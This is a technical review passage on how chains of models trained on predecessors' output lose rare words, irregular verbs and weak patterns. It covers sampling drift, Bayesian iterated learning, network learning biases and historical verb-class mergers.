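O(t) = wᵣ · Oᵣ(t) + wᵢ · Oᵢ(t)

Kirov and Cotterell count 168 irregular verbs among the 4,039 verbs, or 4.2 percent. A model that made all of them regular and got everything else right would still score 95.8 percent.

Kirov and Cotterell tested a program that learns rules for forming the past tense. On the verbs it had trained on, it scored 96.0 percent overall, with 99.9 percent of the regular verbs correct and none of the irregular ones. On new verbs, it scored 94.5 percent overall and their neural network scored 95.1 percent, but the network got 28.6 percent of the irregular verbs right and the program again got none.

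The score against the teacher can hide losses in the same way. If a handover changes a share c of all forms, and irregular forms make up a share w of the list, up to c/w of the irregular forms may have changed. For example, if irregular forms make up 4.2 percent of the list and the teacher score is 99.76 percent, almost 6 percent of the irregular forms could have changed in a single handover. The bound also holds within each class, so researchers can check whether losses are concentrated among the irregular forms by recording both scores for each class.

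The regular and irregular classes have to come from the original data and stay fixed. If a researcher sorts the forms again in each generation, *wringed* will count as a correct regular form, and the irregular class will contain only the survivors. A score weighted by frequency measures how often a reader would meet an error, but it makes the loss of rare forms look small. In the five-verb language, the third model has the right form for 60 percent of the verbs, but those verbs account for 85 percent of the past-tense verbs in running text.

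Another option is to average the class scores with equal weights. In the uniform condition at generation 3, the regular forms scored 99.31 percent and the irregular forms 34.02 percent, so the equal-weight average is 66.7 percent, while the overall score is 96.06 percent. The choice of average can change which method looks best. In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), which studied image classifiers rather than a chain of models, the training condition with the highest overall accuracy did not have the highest average per-class accuracy. However, the differences between the conditions with synthetic images were small compared with the variation between training seeds.

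Scores on small classes are also noisy. The irregular scores in the uniform condition correspond to 38, 36 and 33 forms out of 97, so the decline after the first generation may be only five forms. A test set can reduce this problem by including more rare items than ordinary text would. Guo and colleagues, who report a 42.7 percent fall in English irregular forms over ten generations of language models, tested equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs.

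Some errors don't mean that a generation has lost a pattern. Corkery and colleagues calculate that no model could score more than 99.85 percent on their version of the 4,039 verbs, because their networks receive only a verb's sounds. *Write* and *right* are therefore the same input, though their past tenses are *wrote* and *righted*. Other verbs, such as *spring*, have two accepted past tenses, and a model that gives one is marked wrong if the data lists the other. A researcher can accept either form when scoring against the original data, but should still record a switch between them as a change from the teacher.

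Per-class scores can miss damage within a class. In a chain of image models, a rare class can keep its share of the images while its typical members disappear, so counting the images in that class would not reveal the loss.

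## How much rare material is lost through sampling alone

Before training any network, a researcher can calculate how many words a chain should lose simply because each text has a limited length. If a real chain loses more or fewer words than this baseline, something besides sampling is affecting how many words survive.

### The chance that a word goes missing

Suppose a word has frequency p and the teacher produces M tokens, each drawn independently. One draw misses the word with probability 1 − p, so all M draws miss it with probability

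P(absent) = (1 − p)^M ≈ e^(−pM)

The approximation works when p is small. It depends only on pM, the number of times the word should appear on average.

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) considers a word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. A new text of the same length should contain the word once on average, but has a 37 percent chance of not containing it at all. That chance is 14 percent for a word with two expected occurrences, 0.7 percent for five, and about one in 22,000 for ten. If the teacher produces 300,000 tokens instead of 100,000, the first word's chance of vanishing falls to 5 percent.

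The formula assumes independent draws, but words in real text cluster by topic, so it underestimates the loss of clustered words. A word expected to occur three times will be missing 5 percent of the time if its occurrences are independent. If the word always occurs three times in a single passage, the text will contain one such passage on average, and the chance that it contains none is 37 percent.

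### Why words disappear although their average frequency stays the same

Population geneticists have studied repeated random sampling for a century. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, traces it to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wanted to know how quickly a population of limited size loses genetic variety by chance. In what geneticists now call the Wright–Fisher model, each generation's gene copies are random draws, with replacement, from those of the previous generation. For a chain of texts, a word plays the part of a gene variant, and a text of M tokens plays the part of a population with M gene copies. If a word occurs n times in one text, its count in the next follows a binomial distribution:

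n(next) ~ Binomial(M, n/M)

The mean of this distribution is M · n/M = n, so the word's expected frequency never changes, but its actual frequency varies, with a variance of p(1 − p)/M after one handover. These changes accumulate because each text is sampled using the word frequencies of the previous one. After t handovers the variance is about t times as large, as long as t is much smaller than M.

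If a model gives unseen words no probability, a word whose count reaches zero is lost permanently. A neural language model gives every word in its vocabulary at least a tiny probability, so a lost word can return in principle.

Riis's drift theorem covers these results and also gives the probability that a word eventually disappears. Because the word's count keeps fluctuating, it eventually reaches either zero or M, where the word makes up the whole text. The average final count for a word that starts with k copies is still k, so the word has a k/M chance of filling the text and a 1 − k/M chance of disappearing.

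The theorem also covers the case where each generation replaces only a fraction α of the text. Replacing less text slows extinction but does not change the chance that it eventually happens. A word with one copy disappears in a single handover with probability about αe^(−α), which is 37 percent when the whole text is replaced, 30 percent when half is replaced and 19 percent when a quarter is replaced.

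### A rare and a common word over ten handovers

Take a text of 100,000 tokens in which one word occurs once and another occurs 1,000 times. The rare word's chance of survival follows from a method that Fisher used for new mutations. A single copy leaves a random number of copies in the next text, one on average, and the word dies out only if all their lines of descent die out. If s(t) is the chance that the word is still present after t handovers, then

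s(t) = 1 − e^(−s(t−1)), with s(0) = 1

| Handovers | Chance that the rare word is present | Average copies if it is present | Common word: average count ± one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1.6 | 1,000 ± 31 |
| 2 | 47% | 2.1 | 1,000 ± 44 |
| 3 | 37% | 2.7 | 1,000 ± 54 |
| 5 | 27% | 3.7 | 1,000 ± 70 |
| 10 | 16% | 6.3 | 1,000 ± 99 |

The rare word's average count across all chains stays at one. After ten handovers, it is absent from 84 percent of chains and has about six copies on average in the rest. In Fisher's figures, a neutral mutation likewise has a 2 percent chance of surviving 100 generations, and those that survive have about 50 copies on average. The common word becomes a little more or less common but has practically no chance of disappearing.

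The rate of loss also falls over time. The first handover removes 37 percent of the words that occur once, but the tenth removes only 8 percent of those still present, because by then the remaining words tend to occur more often. Sampling drift therefore normally produces a steep early loss, which is not by itself evidence of another cause.

A few extra copies of a word in the original text greatly improve its chance of survival. A word with five copies has a 58 percent chance of surviving ten handovers, one with ten copies has 82 percent and one with twenty has 97 percent. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that a word with λ copies survives k handovers with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word with 1,000 copies therefore has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 1,000 handovers. How long a word lasts is roughly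 proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that this kind of forgetting is slow, which is true of fairly frequent words but not of words that occur once or twice. It takes even longer for the text to be reduced to a single repeated word. *Position* reports that the expected number of generations until this happens is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy.

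### How diversity can hold steady while the vocabulary shrinks

One standard measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen tokens are different words:

H = 1 − Σ p²

where the sum runs over all the words. Geneticists call the equivalent measure heterozygosity. After one handover, the average of a word's squared frequency is p² plus the variance, p(1 − p)/M. Adding this up over all the words gives

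expected H(next) = (1 − 1/M) · H

With 100,000 tokens, ten handovers therefore reduce the expected diversity by only 0.01 percent, and halving it would take about 69,000 handovers. Fisher called the corresponding loss in a breeding population "almost inconceivably slow". Charlesworth explains that Fisher's formula gave only half the true rate, and that work by the geneticist Sewall Wright exposed the error. But even the corrected rate is tiny in a large population.

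The measure changes so little because common words dominate it. A word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens adds almost nothing to the chance that two tokens differ, so thousands of such words can vanish with hardly any effect on H. Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024) make the same point about conservation in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* In their example, a sample of Magellanic penguins had 45 variants of one immune gene. A new population founded by two of these birds would keep 75 percent of the heterozygosity on average, but two birds can carry at most four variants, so at least 41 of the 45 would be lost. Researchers studying a chain of models likewise need to count the surviving words as well as measure overall diversity.

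### Refitting a bell curve

The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Start with a bell curve that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Draw n values from it, calculate their mean and variance, use these to define a new bell curve, and repeat. If μ is the mean and σ² the variance, each round gives

μ(next) = μ + σZ/√n

σ²(next) = σ² · X/(n − 1)

where Z is a random draw from the original bell curve and X is a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with an average of n − 1. The variance is therefore multiplied by a random factor that averages 1, and its expected value never changes.

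In almost every chain, however, the variance shrinks towards zero. A rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the starting value, and such small losses add up. With n = 100, the variance of a typical chain falls by about 1 percent per round. After 100 rounds it is about 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.60, and values more than two units from the curve's centre have fallen from 4.6 percent of the distribution to about 0.1 percent. As with rare words, the average over all chains does not show this loss, because a few chains whose variance has grown balance the many whose variance has shrunk.

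Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 such chains with n = 100. The standard deviation tended to zero in all of them, while the means settled at different values. They also proved that the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after k rounds is at most (σ₀/ε) · e^(−k/(4n−1)), where σ₀ is its starting value. The number of rounds needed to bring this bound down to a given level grows in proportion to the sample size n.

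Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, lets the sample size change from round to round and finds that the variance is certain to vanish if and only if the sum 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + 1/M₃ + … is infinite, where M₁, M₂ and so on are the sample sizes. The variance is therefore certain to vanish with samples of 100, 200, 300 and so on, but some may remain forever with samples of 100, 400, 900 and so on.

*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that treats refitting as a random walk. With a fixed sample size, the expected squared distance of the curve's mean from the true value grows without limit. Ott proves that the mean of each individual chain settles at some finite value. Both results hold for the bell curve, because the expected value depends heavily on a few chains whose means end up very far from the true value.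 This is therefore collapse if a researcher defines it by the average error across chains, but not if the definition requires a single chain's error to keep growing.

### Why word sequences disappear before single words

A phrase is at most as common as its rarest word, and usually much less common. Suppose *itinerant* occurs three times in a text, in three different phrases. The word has a 5 percent chance of being absent from the next text, but each phrase has about a 37 percent chance of being absent. All three phrases will appear in the next text only about a quarter of the time.

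Riis tested this with trigram models, which choose each word according to how often it followed the previous two in the training text. If those two words never appeared together in that text, the model uses only the last one or, if necessary, overall word frequencies. Riis fitted such models to the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin and replaced the whole text with the model's output at each of twelve generations.

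| Author | Share of different words remaining | Share of different three-word sequences remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 0.473 | 0.211 |
| Austen | 0.449 | 0.169 |
| Darwin | 0.408 | 0.165 |

After a sequence has disappeared, the model can keep generating text by falling back on shorter contexts, which sometimes brings the sequence back. But many phrases share these shorter contexts, so the prose becomes more generic. The text can lose much of an author's characteristic phrasing even though the individual words remain.

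Sampling drift removes unwanted rare forms too. In a small trial, Riis added unusual spellings to Austen's text and ran the same loop. The number of spelling variants fell, but so did the number of legitimate rare words.

When Riis replaced only half of the text at each generation, 0.836 of Doyle's vocabulary remained, compared with 0.473 under full replacement. The drift theorem does not explain such a large difference. If the half that is kept is chosen at random each generation, as the theorem assumes, a word with one copy has about a 17 percent chance of surviving twelve generations, compared with 14 percent under full replacement. The program may instead have kept the same passages every time, which would have permanently protected the words in them.

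### A prediction with nothing to fit

The Wright–Fisher model can predict the results of an experiment from only the word counts in the first text and the length of the later ones, with no adjustable parameters. The expected number of surviving words is the sum of each word's chance of survival. Suppose a text has 100 rare words, of which 60 occur once, 20 twice, 10 three times and 10 five times. After twelve handovers, words in these groups have survival chances of 14, 25, 36 and 52 percent, so about 22 of the 100 should remain.

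Le tested this kind of prediction on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Le trained the first trigram model on 30,000 tokens of one book and each later model on 30,000 tokens generated by its predecessor. Each chain ran for twelve generations with five random seeds. Le measured *coverage*, the share of a reference set of rare items that is still present. Here the rare items were all words outside the source's 1,000 most frequent, and Le divided each generation's share by the first generation's. Le predicted coverage by replacing the model with a random draw from the previous text's word counts.

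Coverage fell to 0.20 for Darwin and 0.18 for Melville, matching the predictions to two decimal places. For both books, the predictions were within 0.028 of the measured coverage at every generation, including in chains that received fresh data. An earlier version of Le's work assumed that chains lose a constant share of their rare words at each step, and its predictions were off by up to 0.17. A constant rate cannot reproduce the slowing losses that sampling drift causes.

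Le's trigram models give unseen words a little probability, but by the weights Le reports, a lost word should reappear at most about once in a thousand generations, so its loss is practically permanent.

This agreement covers only which words survive. Perplexity on human text also rose, by a factor of 7.7 for Darwin and 4.1 for Melville, and by the last generation the output included strings such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids". A random draw of single words ignores word order, so it cannot predict this kind of damage.

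### When a chain departs from the prediction

Le also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to write Darwin's text one character at a time. Each generation was trained from scratch on 60,000 characters. After six handovers, coverage was only 0.04. Sampling drift cannot explain this, because even if every rare word had occurred just once, about 24 percent should have survived.

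Most of the loss came at the first handover, when the model misspelled most of the rare words. Misspellings are easy to make when a model writes letter by letter. If it chooses each letter correctly 90 percent of the time, it will spell a ten-letter word correctly only 35 percent of the time. A model that writes whole words can't misspell a rare word, though it can still fail to produce it.

The opposite happened with OPT-125m, a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters. Le first trained it further on 4,000 passages of 64 tokens from wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each later generation, Le started again from the original pretrained weights and trained on the same amount of the previous generation's output.

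| | Coverage predicted by sampling drift | Coverage in the OPT-125m chain |
|---|---|---|
| First handover | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Tenth generation | 0.33 | 0.59 |

At the first handover, the chain lost slightly more words than predicted. The model may not have matched the word frequencies of its training text exactly, or the clustering of words within passages may have increased the loss. After that, the chain lost far fewer words than the baseline. Le's explanation is that every generation can draw rare words from the pretrained weights.

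Le's measure counts any rare word from the full wikitext-2 source, including words that were not in the first generation's sample. Rare words that the model learned in pretraining can therefore make up for others that have disappeared, so the figure of 0.59 does not necessarily mean that 59 percent of the first text's rare words survived. To separate survival from replacement, a researcher would have to record the rare words in the first text and track only those. The trigram chains do not have this problem, because their models have practically no way of producing words absent from their training text.

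Coverage below the baseline suggests losses in learning or generation. These may come from misspellings, a low temperature, a cut-off that discards unlikely words, or the learner's bias towards common patterns. Coverage above the baseline suggests rare words are entering from outside the teacher's text, through pretrained or inherited weights, human-written prompts or fresh data.

Identifying which of these is responsible for the gap requires a further experiment. For example, training the same network from random weights would remove the pretrained reserve. If coverage then fell to the baseline or below, the reserve would be the likely explanation.

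Causes with opposite effects can also cancel out. The OPT-125m chain's coverage started below the predicted curve and ended above it, so it crossed the curve somewhere in between. A researcher who measured coverage only at that point would have wrongly attributed all the losses to sampling drift.

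## How the learner's own preferences push the data towards regular patterns

A learner's bias moves the data in a consistent direction, unlike sampling drift, which leaves a word's expected frequency the same from one text to the next. If a network learns the past-tense ending *-ed* more readily than changes of vowel, each generation of training moves the data a little towards *-ed*. Cognitive scientists have worked out where these shifts lead when the learners follow Bayes' rule, and researchers often use that result to think about neural networks.

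### Why a chain of Bayesian learners ends at its prior

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each possible language h a probability before the learner has seen any data. After seeing data d, the learner works out a new probability, the posterior:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the probability that a speaker of h would produce d, and P(d) is that probability averaged over all languages, weighted by the prior. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a language. Memory limits or experience in another domain can contribute to the prior, so it need not be innate or specific to language.

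Suppose each learner samples, meaning it picks a language at random in proportion to the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the probability that a learner speaks a given language then converges to that language's prior probability, whatever data the chain started from.

The proof begins with a teacher whose language is a random draw from the prior. The probability that this teacher speaks h and produces d is P(h) · P(d | h). By Bayes' rule, this equals P(d) · P(h | d), which is the probability that the learner receives d and then draws h from the posterior. The learner's language is therefore also a random draw from the prior. Once the distribution of languages in a chain matches the prior, it stays the same in every later generation.

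Each learner's language depends only on the one before it, so the sequence of languages is a Markov chain. If learners can eventually move from any language to any other, and the chain is not locked into a fixed cycle, the probability of each language converges to the same value whatever the starting language. Intuitively, the starting point stops mattering because the original data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

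Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that agree about half of all objects. Each learner sees one example, speakers make errors 5 percent of the time, and learners start with a 60 percent prior probability for the first language. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, the next four learners have 36, 50, 56 and 58 percent chances, respectively, of speaking the first, according to their formulas.

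If each learner instead adopts the single most probable language, the first language's long-run share is 95 percent for any prior between 50 and 95 percent. When an example fits both languages equally well, a sampling learner picks the first language 60 percent of the time, but this learner picks it every time. Only an error about an object on which the languages differ can move the chain away from the first language, and the chance of that is 2.5 percent per handover. A slight preference can therefore produce an almost uniform outcome, and a researcher cannot infer the strength of the preference from that outcome.

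### Two names for one object

The same theory applies to competing variants within a language. Suppose an object has two names and each learner hears it named ten times. Let θ be the probability of using the first name. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, give the learners a Beta prior, whose density is proportional to

[θ(1 − θ)]^(a − 1)

When a is 1, all values of θ are equally likely in advance. When a is below 1, values near 0 and 1 are more likely, so the learner expects speakers to stick to one name. When a is above 1, the learner expects a mixture.

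After hearing the first name x times, the learner's average estimate of θ is (x + a)/(10 + 2a), as if it had already heard each name a times. A sampling learner draws θ from the posterior, which is a Beta distribution with parameters x + a and 10 − x + a. It then names the object ten times for the next learner, using the first name with probability θ. Here are two chains in which the first learner hears the first name seven times out of ten:

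| | Prior favouring consistency (a = 0.1) | Prior favouring mixture (a = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| First learner's average estimate of θ | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average count of the first name after five handovers | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Long-run chance that all ten uses agree | 77% | 2% |
| Long-run chance of a split between 4–6 and 6–4 | 5% | 49% |

The preference for consistency is hard to detect in a single learner, whose estimate matches the data. The average over many chains of learners also barely changes. But the individual chains diverge, with some ending up with only the first name and others with only the second.

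With ten observations, sampling drift alone would eventually make one name take over. The prior determines how easily the other comes back. A learner who has heard the same name ten times still gives the other an average probability of 25 percent when a is 5, but only 1 percent when a is 0.1. More data slows the movement towards the prior. When a is 5, the average count moves halfway to an even split at each handover with ten observations, but only 9 percent of the way with a hundred.

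If each learner uses its average estimate of θ instead of sampling a value, the chain no longer converges to the prior. Reali and Griffiths show that it instead follows the Wright–Fisher model with mutation, in which each name has a constant chance of turning into the other.

### People naming objects and predicting coins

Reali and Griffiths tested these predictions on people. In their first experiment, 30 students learned invented names for six moving objects. Each object appeared ten times, with its two names split anywhere from 0–10 to 5–5. The students then chose a name for each object ten times. On average, they chose the less common name 0.3 times when it had appeared 0 times, 0.9 when it had appeared once, 1.6 for twice, 3.6 for three times, 4.7 for four and 5.0 for five. Only six of the 30 consistently used a single name for each object. Most of the students appeared to match the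 frequencies they had heard.

The second experiment used the same task in ten chains of five people, with each person's answers used to train the next. By the fourth generation, every object in every chain had a single name. The sampling model fitted the data better than the model in which learners use their average estimate. Its best fit was at *a* = 0.026, which represents an extremely strong preference for consistency.

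A third experiment tested whether chains of people always end this way. Participants watched ten coin flips and predicted ten more, and their predictions became the next person's flips. The first person in each chain saw a split of nine to one, which the experimenter arranged by secretly switching to a two-headed or two-tailed coin. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved back towards an even split, and the best-fitting value of a was 4.38. In the tenth, the first participant predicted ten tails and later participants also predicted extreme splits. Reali and Griffiths fitted this chain better with a prior that put 5 percent of its weight on the coin being biased.

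The contrast between names and coins is good evidence that the participants' expectations set the direction of change, but the speed is harder to explain. Even with a = 0.026, the sampling model implies that at least 45 percent of chains starting from a 5–5 split would still contain both names after four handovers, but none of the real chains did. The model treats a person's ten answers as independent draws, so a habit of repeating an earlier answer would make people more consistent than it predicts. Such a habit is part of how people produce answers and may have little to do with what they believe about names.

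### What plays the part of the prior in a network

A neural network's preferences come from its design, starting weights and training procedure, not from an explicit probability for each language. The order in which a network learns things is one sign of its preferences, because a network whose training stops early keeps what it learned first. For networks that invent signals in a game, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the bias towards compositional languages as an advantage in learning speed.

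Linear networks provide a simple example of how this works. They only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, so researchers can solve their training exactly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses them to study how children learn concepts. The theory splits the data into patterns, each linking a group of inputs to a group of outputs. A pattern's strength measures how much it contributes to the correlation between inputs and outputs. The difference between plants and animals is a strong pattern because it involves many items and properties, while the difference between two kinds of plant is weaker.

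Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, extended this theory to chains. Every generation restarts from very small weights, trains for a fixed time and passes on its outputs for every input. In the simplest case, a network with two layers of weights changes the strength of a pattern from π to

π(next) = π / [1 + (π/π₀ − 1) · e^(−2πT)]

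where π₀ is the pattern's tiny starting strength and T is the training time. The exponent contains π itself, so stronger patterns also train faster. With π₀ = 0.001 and T = 2.5, three patterns change as follows:

| Generation | Strong pattern | Middle pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.83 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 1.54 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
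| 4 | 2.99 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

The weak pattern is gone after two handovers. The middle one loses only 8 percent in the first, but each loss makes the next generation learn it more slowly, and it collapses in the fourth. A pattern that seems stable after one or two generations may therefore already be disappearing.

By contrast, a network with a single layer of weights, trained for the same time in the same simplest case, loses about 8 percent of every pattern at each handover, whatever the pattern's strength. It therefore never separates the regular part of the language from the rest. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a chain of linear networks can remove weak patterns and keep strong ones only if the networks have more than one layer of weights. They compare the small starting weights to a prior centred on zero, and the chain of single-layer networks eventually returns to that prior.

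They also prove that a single generation, even if stopped at the right moment, cannot always complete the strong pattern before the weak one starts to form. The two may overlap, as the 0.13 in the first generation shows. Repeated handovers widen the gap between them until the strong pattern is complete before the weak one begins. The best depth for this is about 1 − 2 ln(π₀) layers, or 15 when π₀ is 0.001.

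Jarvis and colleagues applied the theory to a family of artificial languages in which part of each signal describes an object's features and another part is a name unique to that object. In all these languages, the strongest of the three kinds of pattern links compositional features to compositional signals. In a simulation, a deep network removed the weakest kind over ten generations, while the other two kept their strength. The unique names turned into blends predictable from the object's features.

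Jarvis and colleagues contrast this stable result with the degradation described in research on model collapse. Their own formula weakens the contrast, because a model trained for a finite time never learns a pattern completely. In the table's example, even the strong pattern would collapse after about 90 generations. With twice the training time, it would last for more than a hundred million generations, but the weak pattern would still disappear within seven.

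The theory also leaves out sampling drift and the bottleneck, which add to the loss in a real chain. Each network passes on exact numerical outputs for the whole dataset, so there is no random sampling and no unseen example. This isolates the effect of stopping early. The networks are linear and cannot produce new signals, so any structure has to be in the language from the start.

A pattern can also be favoured because networks learn it consistently, not only because they learn it quickly. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (2022) examined repeated retraining in a signalling game and found that networks relearned the same compositional links in each generation, while the non-compositional links fluctuated and weakened. The paper explains this by arguing that retraining strengthens what networks learn consistently from every new start, whereas accidents of one network's training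 do not recur.

### Copies that improve before they get worse

Losing weak patterns can be useful if those patterns are noise. *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) reported that student networks had lower error rates on held-out data than teachers of the same capacity. This was surprising because a student might be expected at best to match a teacher of the same size.

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) gave the first theoretical explanation of self-distillation, which means training a model on the predictions of another with the same architecture. The paper studies models that fit a function to data under a penalty for complicated functions, a form of regularization in the machine-learning sense. Each round of self-distillation further limits the number of basic components that the solution can use.

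In a simplified version with a constant penalty, each round multiplies the size of a component by d/(d + c), where d is how strongly the data support the component and c is the size of the penalty. If c is 1, a component with a d of 10 keeps 91 percent of its size after one round and 75 percent after three. A component with a d of 0.1 keeps 9 percent after one round and less than 0.1 percent after three.

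Mobahi and colleagues found that a few rounds of training on a predecessor's outputs may reduce overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its data, but further rounds can cause underfitting, in which it misses real structure. Performance that improves in the second generation may therefore decline by the fifth. The early improvement may come from the same process that removes rare patterns, since a pattern with little support in the data may be either noise or a real exception.

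### Quantifiers and language models

A learner's bias can also create a pattern that the original data lacked. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) discuss words such as *many*, *few* and *every* in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*. If many people ride a heavy bike to work, then many people ride a bike to work. *Few* allows the reverse inference, from bikes to heavy bikes. Linguists call both words monotone, and simple words of this kind seem to be monotone in all languages. "An even number of" allows neither inference, and no known language has a simple word for it.

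In thirty trials, LSTM networks trained to judge sentences learned the monotone "at least 4" faster than the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2", although nobody had designed them to prefer monotone meanings. Carcassi and colleagues then built chains of 300 generations. Each generation had ten small networks that learned from the previous generation's judgements. The chains started from random meanings, which are hardly ever close to monotone, but the meanings became almost fully monotone across many bottleneck sizes and training lengths.

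These chains reveal the preferences of networks, which may differ from those of people. Simple determiners such as "every" also seem to be conservative, which means that you can check whether every dog barks by looking only at dogs. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that networks learn conservative meanings no faster than others, while people learn them faster when the sentence makes clear that the new word is a determiner. There is therefore no obvious reason why a chain of such networks would preserve this feature of human language.

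Large language models start with much richer preferences because they have already been trained on a great deal of human text. According to *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases in these models. Their experiments used in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Shaping Shared Languages* also argues that in model collapse, which researchers usually regard as drift, generated text gradually adapts to suit models instead of people.

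Guo and colleagues, who retrain the model's weights, name four tendencies that together act as a language model's prior. The model favours frequent items, simple patterns and coherence between nearby words, and it compresses text without any pressure for the result to be understood.

### What remains true without Bayes' rule

Gradient descent, which trains a network through small repeated adjustments to its weights, does not sample from a posterior. Griffiths and Kalish note that it can be interpreted as choosing the most probable hypothesis, in which case a chain should exaggerate the prior. But that interpretation leaves out some of the effects of early stopping, dropout and low-temperature output, so there is no reason to expect a chain of networks that use them to match a prior exactly.

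A weaker result needs no Bayesian assumption. Suppose an irregular verb becomes regular with probability r at each handover, and a regular one becomes irregular with probability i. If these rates stay constant, the long-run share of regular verbs is

r / (r + i)

If irregular verbs become regular at a rate r of 2 percent, and regular verbs become irregular at a rate i of 0.1 percent, 95 percent of verbs end up regular, whatever the starting share. A researcher can measure both rates directly without knowing what causes the changes. Halving i has the same effect on the final share as doubling r, so errors in both directions matter.

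This chain approaches its end point slowly. If all the verbs start out irregular, 82 percent are still irregular after ten handovers, and the distance to the end point takes 33 handovers to halve. Experiments with ten generations are therefore better for measuring the direction and speed of change than for finding its end point.

Constant rates are a simplification, because r may rise as more verbs become regular and the next network sees more evidence for the rule. If i is zero, the chain can never recover an exception it has lost. The analysis also assumes that the learners stay the same. Chazelle and Wang (2016) prove in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that lengthening the training sessions slightly and steadily is enough for a chain to keep what it was taught. The prior therefore prevails in the long run only if later learners do not receive enough extra evidence to counter it.

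### Did the learner or the update rule do the sharpening?

Ring (2026), in *The Min-Max theory of language behavior*, ran a chain with GPT-2, an early language model trained mostly on English. In the first generation, the model assigned 92 percent probability to sentences with the subject before the verb and 8 percent to the reverse order. The rarer order fell below 1 percent by generation 5, and the dominant one reached 99.8 percent by generation 10. Ring attributes this to the pretrained model's strong preference for English word order, though a fall in a rare pattern's share is not enough on its own to show that the learner has a preference against it.

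That preference alone does not explain the result. Ring describes the handover as proportional, so an order with a 50 percent share in one generation makes up half of the next training corpus. If the learner reproduces those proportions, a share of 8 percent stays at 8 percent on average. A chain of samplers with GPT-2's initial preference as their prior would also have stopped near 8 percent, but this chain went well beyond that preference. Something must have exaggerated the majority at each step. Ring does not specify whether or how GPT-2 was retrained between generations, so the cause could be the learner or the rest of the procedure.

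An update rule alone can produce such a cascade. Suppose a learner has no preference and copies the proportions in its data perfectly, but the researcher generates each new corpus at a temperature of 0.8. The rarer order then falls from 8 percent to 4.5, 2.2 and 0.8 percent over three handovers.

Ring also ran chains of small transformers that started from random weights in each generation. The subject-first order stayed at 49 to 52 percent of cases. This doesn't rule out an update rule that exaggerates whichever order is ahead, because such a rule would have almost no effect near an even split. A fairer test would start these networks at 8 percent as well.

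An even simpler control replaces the network with a program that reproduces exactly the proportions in its training data. If the rare order still disappears, the update rule is the cause. If it stays at 8 percent, the researcher can replace the program with an untrained network and then with a pretrained one. A decline that begins only with the pretrained network would suggest that the preferences came from pretraining.

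## Which exceptions survive: frequency, resemblance and distinctive form

English still has about 160 verbs that form their past tense without *-ed*, although a long enough chain of learners who all favour regular patterns might be expected to remove every exception. Three things can protect an exception. Learners may hear it so often that they memorise it, as with *went*. It may resemble other exceptions, as *forsook* resembles *took* and *shook*. Or its class may have a form that is distinct from the dominant class. A change in pronunciation can remove this distinction for a whole class at once.

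### When a class loses its distinguishing mark

Hare and Elman tested that case in their 1992 simulation of Old English weak verbs. These verbs all took a suffix, but their classes differed in details such as the vowel before it, which was *o* in *lufode* ("loved") and *e* in *nerede* ("saved").

| Class | Verbs in the simulation | Distinguishing mark |
|---|---|---|
| *nerjan*, "save" | 32 | a *y*-like sound at the end of the stem in many forms |
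| *fremman*, "do" | 64 | a final consonant that is double in some forms and single in others |
| *deman*, "judge" | 128 | a long vowel or a final consonant cluster |
| *lufian*, "love" | 256 | none |

During the Old English period, the *y*-like sound became a vowel and the double consonants became single. As a result, the two smallest classes lost their distinguishing features, while the *deman* class kept its own.

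The network's input specified only which verb to inflect and which of six forms to produce. Its output had 12 units for the features that distinguished the classes and 9 for a random pattern that identified the verb. The first network learned the verbs as they were before the sound changes. After 30 passes through the data, it produced the three largest classes correctly. The *nerjan* verbs already had a vowel in place of the *y*-like sound, but they kept their own vowel before the suffix.

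A new network then trained for 10 passes on the verbs as they were after the sound changes. Only three of the 32 *nerjan* verbs and one of the 64 *fremman* verbs leaned towards the *lufian* class. Each later network trained for 10 passes on its parent's output, and the errors in the two small classes grew with every generation. By the sixth, the *nerjan* verbs were almost identical to the *lufian* verbs, and most of the *fremman* verbs had merged with them. The *deman* class, which was large and still had its mark, did not change. The same happened to the real verbs.

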